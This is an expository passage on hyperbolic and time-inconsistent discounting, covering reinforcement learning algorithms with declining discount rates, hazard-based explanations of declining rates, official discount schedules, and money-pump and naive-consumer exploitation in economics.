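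A discount curve tied to dates can have any shape and still be consistent, because the designer picks one set of weights for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent keeps using them. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent with a fixed lifetime, which values all rewards equally up to some final step and gives no weight to later ones. This rule is consistent, but the designer has to know the lifetime in advance.

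### How an agent can postpone a reward for ever

Suppose instead that the agent always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to later steps. At each step it can collect a single reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, rising towards 1.

At step 1 the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It makes the same decision at every step and never collects anything. A longer lookahead doesn't help, because an agent that sees ten steps ahead will always plan to collect nine steps later. At step 1, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58. It plans to collect at step 3 and does so.

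This case is extreme, and not every inconsistent agent fails this way. An agent that always measures t in the curve 1/(1+t) from the present would take the 1/2 immediately, because waiting one step discounts the next reward to 1/3. Board-game programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because most board games don't offer rewards that keep growing with delay.

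They also prove that discount rules that are nearly time-consistent do limited harm. Measured by the agent's original curve, the loss is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the curves it uses at successive steps. Rounding errors in an exponential curve are therefore harmless, but the differences must add up to little compared with the total value at stake. One example shows that the bound is nearly exact. The agent gives a small weight to each future reward and none to the immediate one, so it keeps deferring a steady stream of rewards. Each curve differs from the next by only that small weight, yet over 100 steps the agent collects about one reward instead of the 99 it had planned.

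The agent that waits for ever is naive, because it expects to carry out its plan. Strotz described two things that a sophisticated agent might do instead. The first is to bind itself in advance, as people do when they pay into savings schemes that penalise withdrawals. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. In the Tuesday example, the agent would pay up to 2 units on Monday to guarantee that it waits, since it values waiting at 10 and not waiting at 8. On Tuesday it would pay up to 1 unit to escape the guarantee, which leaves it open to exploitation.

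If the agent can't bind itself, it can choose the best plan among those it will really follow. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player. In the game with rising rewards, one solution is to collect at even-numbered steps and wait at odd ones. At step 1 the agent waits because it knows it will collect 2/3 at step 2, which is much better than nothing. At step 2 it collects because otherwise it wouldn't collect until step 4, which is too far away to matter. Collecting at odd-numbered steps is also a solution, but it yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one solution always exists under their assumptions, but the players may have no obvious way to agree on which to follow. They consider this a further reason to choose consistent discounting from the start.

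### When the curve comes from an unknown hazard

The curve 1/(1+t) can also describe an agent with no bias towards the present. Suppose the agent values money equally on any day, but some event may cancel both payments before they arrive. The event has a constant hazard rate λ, which the agent doesn't know. Peter Sozou proposed this explanation of hyperbolic discounting in 1998.

Let the agent's belief about λ be a gamma distribution with mean α/β, written Gamma(α, β). As with gamma-distributed interest rates, averaging e^(−λt) over this belief gives a hyperbolic curve, here the chance that the payments survive for t days:

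S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α

With α = 1 and β = 1 day, this is 1/(1+t). On Monday the agent therefore values the payments at 8 and 10, as the sliding agent does, and also plans to wait.

If both payments are still on offer on Tuesday, the agent has learned something. A high hazard rate would probably have cancelled them by now, so their survival is evidence that the rate is low. By Bayes' rule, the new density is proportional to the old density multiplied by the chance of surviving for t days:

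λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ) × e^(−λt) = λ^(α−1)e^(−(β+t)λ)

This is the density of Gamma(α, β + t), so the expected hazard rate has fallen from α/β to α/(β + t). Here the agent's beliefs change, whereas with interest rates the extra weight on low values was only a shift in shares of present value.

On Tuesday the belief is Gamma(1, 2), so the chance of surviving one more day is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Wednesday's 30 is worth 20, and the agent keeps to its plan.

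| | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, both agents | 8 | 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday, sliding hyperbolic agent | 16 | 15 | Take the 16 |
| Tuesday, agent with an unknown hazard | 16 | 20 | Wait |

The result holds for any pattern of survival. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) build an agent that, at time t, weights a reward at a later time u by S(u)/S(t), the chance of surviving until u given that it has survived until t. Dividing by S(t) rescales every weight by the same number, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same weights differently, suggesting that an agent able to modify itself could replace 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where t is now the delay until the reward and m is the time since the modification, so that its discount curve always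 starts from the date of the modification.

An agent with an unknown hazard grows more patient the longer it survives. With the curve 1/(1+t), it starts with only an even chance that a reward will last another day. After nine days the chance is 10/11, and after a year it is 366/367. Suppose the agent can have 16 now or 18 tomorrow. On the first day it takes the 16, because the 18 is worth only 9. On day nine it waits, because the 18 is worth about 16.4. These choices are consistent, because if asked on the first day about day nine, the agent would also have chosen to wait. A designer who tested this agent for only a week could badly underestimate how much weight it will later give to distant rewards.

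The agent becomes more patient only while it faces the same hazard. If it moves to a new environment whose dangers it knows nothing about, it should return to its original belief, which will make it impatient again.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model therefore can't explain why people abandon their plans. In their example, people choose in February to do seven hours of paperwork on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, then postpone it when April comes. They think survival should make an agent with an unknown hazard even more resolved to keep to its plan. This slightly overstates the effect, because in the Tuesday example waiting is worth more than taking the money by the same proportion on both days, 10 to 8 and then 20 to 16. But they are right that the model predicts no reversal. They point out that people use "hyperbolic discounting"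 to describe both how an agent compares different choices at one time and how it compares the same choice at different times, and that Sozou explained only the former.

### Inconsistency and new information

Agents often have good reasons to change their plans. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent with an unknown hazard discovers that the rate is 1 per day. The chance that Wednesday's payment survives is then e^(−1), or 37%, so the 30 is worth only 11 and the agent should take the 16. This change is consistent, because on Monday the agent would have approved of taking the 16 in that case. To test for inconsistency, we can ask the agent in advance what it should do after each possible piece of news, and then see whether it does it. The sliding agent fails this test even if there is no news. Strotz wrote that such a person drops yesterday's plan because today's discount function is "the old one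 shifted forward in time".

The absence of good news can also justify a change of plan. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries provide more food but usually ripen later, and either crop may ripen early or disappear before the bird can eat it. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 5, the blackberries are worth 14 and due on day 10, and the hazard rate is 10% a day. Each crop also has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. At the start, the blackberries are worth 7.0 and the raspberries 6.5. If neither has ripened early by day 5, the blackberries are worth 9.3 and the raspberries 10, so the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' initial appeal came from the chance that they would ripen early, and by day 5 half the time in which that could happen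 has passed.

An observer could easily mistake this for present bias. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have given animals and people urges suited to situations like this one. These urges would cause real inconsistency in unusual situations, such as a laboratory experiment in which the payment dates are certain.

An agent can change its behaviour without learning anything new. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows by the same amount every day and an agent that discounts it at a constant 5% a day. The agent should wait until day 20, when the reward's growth rate has fallen to 5% a day, and then collect. The agent planned this switch from waiting to collecting at the outset.

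### Official schedules that restart every year

Governments with declining discount rates usually define them by distance from the present. On the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended for Britain, the rate for standard projects is 3% for the first 30 years and 2.5% for the next 45. Officials who evaluate a project in 2027 start at 3%, and officials in 2057 will start at 3% again. This is called sliding discounting, and it can cause the kind of reversals Strotz described, although nobody chose the schedule out of impatience.

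Suppose a department must eventually dismantle a power station. The job would cost £100 million now, and the cost rises by 2.75% a year after inflation. The discount rate is above 2.75% for the first 30 years and below it after that, so the present value of the cost falls with each year of delay, to £93 million for a job done in year 30, and rises with any further delay. The department therefore plans to do the job in 30 years. But if it recalculates every year and restarts the schedule of discount rates each time, the best date will always be 30 years away, and it will never dismantle the station.

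With a constant rate of 3%, the department would also postpone the job for ever. Tannira and Bettencourt describe this as a seemingly rational but ruinous course, familiar from runaway debt. But with a constant rate, the original calculation would already show that a later date always looks better, so ministers could see what they were agreeing to. Under the restarted schedule, they would agree to a plan with a definite date that nobody will keep.

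The schedule would be consistent if the Treasury tied it to calendar years, with 3% until 2056 and 2.5% from then until 2101. Officials in 2060 would then start at 2.5% unless they had learned something that justified a different rate. They will probably know much more about growth and interest rates by then, and a planner who was unsure whether the long-run rate was 1% or 7% should revise old plans after finding out. But a schedule that returns to 3% regardless of what they have learned doesn't respond to new information. Britain's promise to review the rate every five years allows for learning, but the 3% period still restarts each year between reviews.

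## Building declining discount rates into learning agents

An agent can discount at a declining rate and still keep to its plans if it measures its discount curve from a fixed starting date. Training such an agent is harder, because the usual reinforcement learning algorithms assume the same discount rate at every step.

### Why standard algorithms need a constant γ

Many of these algorithms learn a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. It estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Correct estimates satisfy the Bellman equation,

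Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E means the expected value, R is the next reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. The equation lets the agent learn one step at a time. After each step it adds the reward it received to γ times its best estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate towards that sum.

This works because R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ equals R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃), and the part in brackets is the total that the agent will care about one step later. If the weights are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, always measured from the present, the later rewards are now worth R₂/2 + R₃/3 + R₄/4, but one step later the agent will value them at R₂ + R₃/2 + R₄/3. To get the first total from the second, the agent would have to multiply the R₂ term by 1/2, the R₃ term by 2/3 and the R₄ term by 3/4, which it can't do because it has stored only the sum.

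Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, show that how much breaks depends on whether the discounting is time-consistent. If it is, as for an agent with an unknown hazard, a Bellman equation still exists, but both the estimates and the discount factor now depend on the time t since the start:

Q_t(s, a) = E[R + d_t max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)], where d_t = D(t+1)/D(t)

Here D is the discount curve measured from the start. Sliding hyperbolic discounting isn't time-consistent, so the recursion fails. The designer can then only look for an equilibrium, a policy the agent will still want to follow at each later moment, as in Lattimore and Hutter's game between an agent's successive selves.

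Even when the recursion still holds, a declining rate weakens the guarantee that learning converges. With γ = 0.9, each full round of updates cuts the largest error by at least a tenth, so after 50 rounds at most 0.5% of it remains. For the curve 1/(1+t), the factor d_t starts at 1/2 but approaches 1 over time, so updates at late times hardly reduce the errors. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) offers two remedies. If the task has a known last step, the agent can work backwards from it. Otherwise, the designer can cap d_t at some value below 1. A cap of 0.99 leaves the curve 1/(1+t) unchanged for about the first hundred steps and makes it exponential after that. But a reward 1,000 steps away then gets only about 1/850 of its hyperbolic weight, so the cap removes most of the extra weight that a declining rate gives the distant future.

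The discount factor may also depend on the state. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang's result that the Bellman equation still works if the factor is below 1 on average in the long run, even if it is 1 or more in some states.

### Combining many values of γ

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, William Fedus and colleagues build a hyperbolic agent out of exponential parts. They start from the identity

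1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

If k = 1, every weight w(γ) equals 1, so the hyperbola is the plain average of γᵗ over every γ between 0 and 1. The average of γ is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and so on. Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns this into the earlier average over exponentially distributed hazard rates.

The same weights apply to the agent's value estimates. A value is an expected sum of discounted rewards, so for an agent that follows a fixed policy π,

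Q_hyp^π(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q_γ^π(s, a) dγ

provided the sums are finite. The agent can therefore learn each exponential value with the ordinary algorithm and combine the results. In practice a neural network processes the state once and produces a separate set of estimates for each of a limited number of γ values. The agent adds them up with the right weights and takes the action with the highest total.

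The choice of γ values matters most for distant rewards. With k = 1 and ten evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.95, the combined weight at a delay of 10 steps is 0.087, close to the correct 0.091. At 100 steps it is 0.0006 instead of 0.0099. Fedus and colleagues put more of their values near 1, but they limit the largest because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. At long enough delays, the term with the largest γ makes up almost all of the sum, so the agent discounts at an almost constant rate.

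The identity also requires the same policy for every γ. Suppose an agent can enter a room where it must choose between 10 points after 1 step and 30 points after 4 steps. With k = 1, taking the 10 is worth 10/2 = 5 and taking the 30 is worth 30/5 = 6. An exponential agent prefers the 30 if its γ is above about 0.69 and the 10 otherwise. If each estimate assumes the best choice for its own γ, the average comes to 7.4. The better plan is worth only 6, so the agent would wrongly turn down 7 immediate points to enter the room. Ordinary Q-learning can cause this error because the estimates for each γ use their own best next action.

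### What the experiments found

The first test avoids this problem because the agent makes only one choice. In an environment called Pathworld, path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent can't observe the hazard rate, which is drawn for each episode from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05 per step. A path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or 1.67. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 picks the best path but values the 100-step path at only 0.80. Across all paths, the mean squared error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and at least 0.566 for the exponential agents.

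This advantage depends on knowing the distribution of hazards. When Fedus and colleagues set the hyperbolic agent's k to half the true value, its error rose to 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's. When they drew the hazards from a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, against 0.266 for an exponential agent with γ = 0.975.

They then applied the method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and the hyperbolic version beat the original in 14 of 19 Atari video games. To find out why, they trained another version that learned estimates for many values of γ but chose its actions using only one. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic version, with no significant difference between them. The improvement therefore came from the extra predictions, which seem to help the network learn a more useful representation of the game. The result is not evidence that acting on a hyperbolic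 curve helps, and Atari games contain little of the uncertain hazard that would make it useful.

Moghimi and colleagues call this method "theoretically incoherent" because the agent applies the hyperbolic curve afresh at every step, so its policy may not be the best one for any fixed objective. Their version keeps the many exponential estimates but changes their weights during the episode. After t steps, the weight on each γ is proportional to its original weight times γᵗ. If an agent starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.99, the weight on 0.5 falls to about 0.1% after ten steps. Bayesian updating would produce the same shift, because surviving ten steps is evidence that the hazard is low.

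Across 50 Atari games, the version with changing weights did better than the one with fixed weights in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. An agent that received the elapsed time as an input but kept the inconsistent objective did considerably worse, so the advantage doesn't come only from knowing the elapsed time. But the changing weights also make the agent more patient as a game proceeds, and some of the gain may come from patience rather than consistency. Since both agents start from the same hyperbolic curve, we can't tell from this comparison whether hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting.

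A declining rate doesn't always favour later rewards. Moghimi and colleagues work out the best choice in a simple task with six targets at different distances, some of which are gambles. An agent that maximises average reward chooses a nearer target under the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+t) than under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8. Two risk-averse agents choose more distant targets, where the payoffs are safer. The hyperbolic curve is steeper than the exponential at first and flatter later, so its effect depends on how far away the attractive options are.

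### An equation with a clock

Schultheis and colleagues treat the same problem in continuous time. Let V(x, t) be the most reward the agent can expect from state x onwards, given that it has survived until time t, and let α(t) be the expected hazard rate at that time. They show that

α(t)V(x, t) = max [R + ∂V/∂t + M]

where the maximum is over the possible actions and M is the expected rate at which V changes because the state changes. The left side is the expected loss per unit of time from the chance that everything ends now. The right side is the reward arriving now plus the rate at which the agent's prospects improve. With a constant hazard, V doesn't depend on t, the middle term disappears, and the result is the standard equation for exponential discounting.

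If the belief about the hazard is gamma-distributed, α(t) = α₀/(β₀ + t). Schultheis and colleagues prove that a bounded reward stream has a finite value if α₀ is above 1. The value is infinite if α₀ is 1 or less, as it is for the ordinary hyperbola, and rewards never fall below some positive minimum. To solve the equation, they train a neural network that takes the state and the time as inputs. They pick random states and times, measure how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

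In one test problem, an agent can spend its income now or put it in an account that pays interest for as long as the agent survives. The trained agent spends at first and invests later. A simplified version with a fixed interest rate of 5% shows why. Suppose α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 10 years, so the expected hazard starts at 20% a year. After t years, the agent can expect to survive for another 10 + t years. At the start, an invested pound will earn 5p a year for 10 years on average, or 50p in total, so spending is better. After ten years, the expected survival time is 20 years and the expected interest is a full pound, so the agent should invest from then on. An agent that is certain of a 20% hazard always expects to survive for 5 more years and never invests.

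In the other test, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a larger one further away on the other. It goes to the small reward, stays there for a while, and then sets off for the large one. Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but the agent planned them from the start.

The method needs a complete model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and it probably converges slowly in large problems. Schultheis and colleagues also run it in reverse to infer a discount curve from observed choices. Ko and Huh avoid estimating the value function. Their algorithm simulates many possible futures and calculates how much a small change in the current state would alter the discounted total. It then chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state. This also works for sliding curves, where the goal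 is an equilibrium instead of an optimum. In their tests it was more accurate and stable than methods that learn a value function, but it needs a simulator that allows it to calculate the effects of small changes in the state.

### Patience that comes from better forecasts

A perfectly patient agent can also appear to discount at a declining rate if it forecasts badly. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) consider an agent that wants to maximise the undiscounted sum of its rewards. It estimates a future reward u by simulating it, which gives a noisy signal s = u + ε. The error ε has variance σ²t, which grows in proportion to the delay t. Before the simulation, the agent believes that rewards of this type have mean μ and variance v.

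A sensible agent doesn't take a noisy signal at face value. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

If μ is zero, the average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1+αt). An observer who knew the true values would conclude that the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = α, even though the agent doesn't care about delay itself.

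The agent also reverses its choices. With α = 1 per day, its average estimates in the Monday and Tuesday example match the sliding hyperbolic agent's values on both days. But it wouldn't pay on Monday to restrict its choice, because it expects to have better information on Tuesday. A poor forecast of Wednesday's payment causes the mistaken switch, and a more accurate forecast would prevent it.

This kind of apparent discounting pulls estimates towards the mean of what the agent expects, which may not be zero. If similar rewards are usually worth 1, the agent will overvalue a distant reward worth only 0.5, and will overvalue it more the further away it is. Gabaix and Laibson show that the discount rate falls with delay whenever the error variance grows linearly or more slowly, and stays constant only if the variance grows exponentially in a particular way, which they consider unrealistic.

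An agent whose forecasts improve will therefore act more patiently without any change in its goals. Suppose α is 0.1 per year, so that a benefit 50 years away gets a weight of 1/6. If the agent averages ten independent simulations, α falls to 0.01 and the weight rises to 2/3. With a hundred simulations, the weight is 0.95. More computing time, more experience or a better model of the world could also lower α. Early tests could therefore understate the agent's later patience, as they could when a hazard is unknown. Errors that all the simulations share limit the improvement, as they do when economists pool their forecasts.

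Patience of this kind should also vary between tasks. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards at 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly discounted at all in a foraging task with the same timing. A learning agent might likewise look far-sighted in familiar tasks and short-sighted in new ones. Something similar could happen in neural networks that learn by minimising squared prediction error. When a network can't distinguish good distant outcomes from bad ones, predicting their average minimises that error.

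In principle, an experimenter could distinguish the possible causes of a declining rate. Giving the agent reliable information about the size of a future reward should remove discounting caused by poor forecasts, and guaranteeing that the reward will arrive should remove discounting caused by hazard. An agent with a built-in hyperbolic preference would still discount in both cases.

### One rule for waiting

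Tannira and Bettencourt argue that biology, economics, psychology and reinforcement learning all use the same rule for deciding when to act: wait while the reward's percentage growth rate is higher than the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. The table gives an example from each field.

| Field | Decision | What grows during the wait | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | When an animal should mature | Its fertility | Juvenile mortality plus population growth |
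| Economics | When to extract a mineral | The profit per unit | The owner's discount rate |
| Psychology | When to collect a reward | The size of the reward | Impatience and hazard |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether to explore | The gain from what the agent learns | −ln γ per step |

Exploration fits the rule because information works like an investment. In the earlier choice between a safe option and a risky one with a 10% chance of always yielding 1, if the safe option yields 0.5, trying the risky option once lowers expected immediate reward by 0.4. But it offers a 10% chance of gaining 0.5 on every later step, an average of 0.05 per step. The return is 0.05/0.4, or 12.5% per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 requires 11.1% and will explore, while one with γ = 0.85 requires 17.6% and won't.

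The rule needs care if the discount rate declines. Suppose a reward grows at 4% a year and the agent uses the curve 1/(1+0.1t), so its discount rate starts at 10% and reaches 4% after 15 years. The two rates are then equal, but this is the worst time to collect, because the reward's present value has fallen to 73% of its starting value and is about to rise. After 60 years it reaches 157% of that starting value. An agent that checks only whether waiting slightly longer would help will collect immediately and miss the later gain. For this reason, Tannira and Bettencourt require the reward's growth rate to fall from above the discount rate to below it.

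They also point out that slower growth in rewards has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting. An agent that refuses to wait may discount steeply, or it may expect the reward to spoil. To tell which, an experimenter has to measure or control how the agent expects rewards to change. They still consider it an open question how agents could learn a suitable discount rate from experience.

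### Discounting in agents trained for long tasks

Recent work on language models mostly avoids discounting. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Responses have a limited length, so the total reward is finite without discounting, and the model often receives a single reward at the end for a correct answer. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counted as a step, a γ of 0.99 would reduce the reward for a 1,000-token answer to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a lower γ and raising it gradually, but concludes that this is impractical for similar reasons. Even with a γ of 1, nothing after the end of the episode affects the reward. In this respect the model resembles Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a fixed lifetime, which is time-consistent.

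Discounting can be useful when each step is a whole turn of a conversation or task. *GEM* (2025) trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led the model to use fewer turns and move towards binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. With γ = 0.9, success on the sixth turn is worth 0.59 and success on the tenth only 0.39. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, can't use this incentive, so its users limit the number of turns instead.

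Other researchers let the agent learn how far ahead to look. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), larger values of γ helped with long tasks but made learning less stable, which makes a single γ awkward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* combines estimates for several values of γ, as Fedus and colleagues do, but trains a small network to choose the weights in each state. It uses the γ values only to help the agent learn to predict the undiscounted total. The agent faced three grid-world tasks in turn, whose best horizons ranged from about 16 steps to more than 100. It scored between 36 and 40 points per episode, close to the best agents with a fixed γ. But in the last task, the network learned to give the most weight to a good horizon in only four runs and gave more weight to worse ones in five.

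*AdaGamma* (2026) uses a network to set a separate discount factor for each state. If the network learns by minimising the squared error in the agent's value predictions, the factor becomes almost the same in every state. Without extra terms to prevent this, it falls to the lowest value allowed, probably because the near future is easier to predict and the agent can reduce its errors by ignoring everything later. The factors continued to vary between states when the training objective also required them to be consistent with the rewards the agent later received.

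## Whether others can exploit an agent whose discount rate declines

An agent that applies the discount curve 1/(1+t) afresh each day will change its preferences from one day to the next without any outside influence. A trader who expects this change can profit by helping the agent act on each day's preferences.

### A money pump in two trades

Suppose the agent owns a claim to 16 units of money payable on Tuesday, and a trader owns a claim to 30 payable on Wednesday. On Monday the agent values these claims at 8 and 10, so it will pay up to 2 to swap. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it will pay up to 1 to swap back. If the trader charges 1.90 for the first swap and 0.90 for the second, the agent ends up with its original claim and 2.80 less money. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump or a Dutch book.

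The trader can earn more by choosing the payments carefully. If Wednesday's payment were just over 24, the agent would pay almost nothing for the first swap but almost 4 to undo it. The agent can lose even more when the delays are longer. If it has a claim to 16 on day 10, it will swap it for 31 on day 20. When day 10 comes, it values the 31 at only 2.8 and will pay up to 13 of its 16 units to swap back.

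The trader can exploit the agent only once with each pair of claims. Under this curve, the agent's preference can switch from the later payment to the earlier one as time passes, but never back, so the trader needs a new pair after Tuesday's swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a pump without this limit. A professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and the dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The professor pays $60 to get from A back to A, and the dean can then start again with the same three contracts.

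The trader's profit from the hyperbolic agent depends on four conditions:

- The agent is naive. If it foresaw the second swap, it would refuse the first.
- The trader knows the agent's curve. A trader who wrongly expected the agent to swap back would have given up 30 for 16 and a small fee.
- The trader has no rivals. On Tuesday, a rival who needed only 1% for a day's wait could pay 29 for the claim to 30 and still make a profit. The agent would take the 29, and the first trader would have made a bad bargain.
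- The agent can't bind itself. If Monday's swap were final, the agent would simply wait and collect 30.

### Foresight and commitment

A sophisticated agent knows on Monday that it would swap back on Tuesday. Accepting the first swap would therefore get it 16 on Tuesday minus two fees, so it declines, keeps its claim and pays no fees. But it also gives up the 30 that it would have preferred on Monday.

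The agent can get the 30 only by buying it on terms that prevent a second swap, and a seller with no competitors can charge nearly the full 2 units that such a deal is worth on Monday. The agent also loses the freedom to respond to news. If there is a 20% chance of learning on Tuesday that Wednesday's payment will fail, the binding deal is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on Monday, no more than the claim the agent already has.

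Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, lists other requirements for a useful commitment. An irreversible contract is risky, so it has to allow for many contingencies, and the chance of a mistake must be small. The contract also has to prevent third parties from undoing it. On Tuesday the agent will want to get out of the contract, so another trader has a reason to help, for example by offering a loan secured on Wednesday's payment.

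An agent that only partly foresees how its preferences will change can end up worse off with a commitment than without one. Suppose it expects that on Tuesday it will prefer taking the 16 to waiting by only 0.5, when the true figure is 1. On Monday it agrees to a penalty of 0.75 if it fails to wait, thinking this will be enough. On Tuesday it takes the 16 anyway, because 16 minus the penalty is 15.25 and waiting is worth only 15 to it. It therefore incurs the penalty without getting the benefit of waiting. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people frequently choose the wrong commitment contract in this way.

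Foresight can even give a trader a new opportunity. Suppose a sophisticated agent already owns a claim to 30, and a trader announces on Monday that he will offer 16 for it on Tuesday. The agent knows it will accept, so on Monday it will pay up to 2 to keep the trader away. It then pays to keep a claim it could have kept for free by refusing the offer. Gustafsson designed a similar "upfront" pump for people with cyclic preferences, in which the victim pays at the start because it correctly predicts its later choices. A real trader would probably rather buy the claim for 16 than accept a fee of 2, but a company that sells commitment devices could earn the fee without making any threat.

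### What competition prevents

Laibson shows how much the absence of rivals matters. In his example, a naive agent with logarithmic utility consumes goods over three days and gives every later day half the weight of the current day. It starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. The table shows how many units it has for each of the three days, following each trade.

| | One trader at a time | Competing traders |
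|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1 the agent wants equal amounts for days 2 and 3, because it gives them the same weight. On day 2 it wants twice as much for day 2 as for day 3. Each time, a trader without rivals offers a deal that the agent is only just willing to accept, and keeps the difference. The agent ends up with less on every day, and the traders gain about a third of a unit in total.

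Competing traders would exchange units one for one. The agent still changes its plan and changes it back, but its holdings always add up to 6, so it can't end up with less of everything. If the agent is sophisticated, even a trader without rivals can't profit, because the agent would reject any offer that profits the trader.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that, in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The theorem holds for any beliefs about one's own future behaviour, including completely naive ones. It requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition that protects consumers in markets.

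In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. The naive agent in the table trades half a unit twice, so a 2% charge would cost it about 0.02 units. The loss is small because competition keeps the charge close to the real cost of trading.

The theorem rules out pumping, but access to a market can still harm the agent. In an example from Laibson, a sophisticated agent has 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and can trade freely at fair prices. On day 1 it foresees that if it consumes 2.5 units, it will divide the remaining 3.5 two to one on day 2, leaving only 1.17 for day 3. Since it can't protect day 3, it consumes more on day 1, and the final amounts are 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so no one has pumped the agent, but by its preferences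 on each of the three days, it would have been better off without the market.

According to the theorem, an AI agent that trades standard goods on an open exchange with low fees should be safe from exploitation. The theorem gives much less reason to think an agent is safe if it has to deal with a single platform, especially one that can set a different price for each customer.

### Contracts designed for naive customers

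Companies more often offer a contract that looks good to customers who misjudge their own future behaviour than sell people the same claim twice. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Overestimating Self-Control*, studied 7,978 members of three American health clubs over three years. They found that members with a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.8 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per expected visit, although the clubs also offered single visits for $10.

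A gym can profit in this way because customers weigh the monthly fee against more visits than they will make. Some members may have wanted a flat fee to commit themselves to exercising, since it makes each extra visit free. But Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka report in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* that a later study found people with overly expensive memberships overestimated even their past attendance. Experience did little to improve their choices, so a naive customer may stay naive for a long time.

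Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, show that competition doesn't prevent this kind of harm. In their model, a borrower receives a loan in period 0 and repays it over periods 1 and 2. When taking out the loan, the borrower cares equally about both repayments. In period 1, it gives the later repayment only a fraction β of the weight it gives the earlier one. A naive borrower expects this fraction to be higher than it will be.

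The table applies their model to the case where β is 0.5 and repaying an amount x causes a burden of x²/2. Interest rates are zero, and both borrowers face fully competitive lenders.

| | Sophisticated borrower | Naive borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | 2 | 3 |
| Expected repayments in periods 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.73 and 0 |
| Actual repayments in periods 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Expected net benefit | 1 | 1.5 |
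| Actual net benefit | 1 | 0.5 |

The naive borrower's contract looks very generous, offering 3 units now for a repayment of 1.73 in period 1. It also lets the borrower repay 1 in period 1 and 2 in period 2 instead. In period 1, the two options feel equally burdensome because the borrower counts only half of the later burden, so the lender needs only a tiny concession to make the borrower defer. The quick schedule puts the whole repayment in period 1 because this maximizes how much more attractive the schedule looks at signing than when payment is due.

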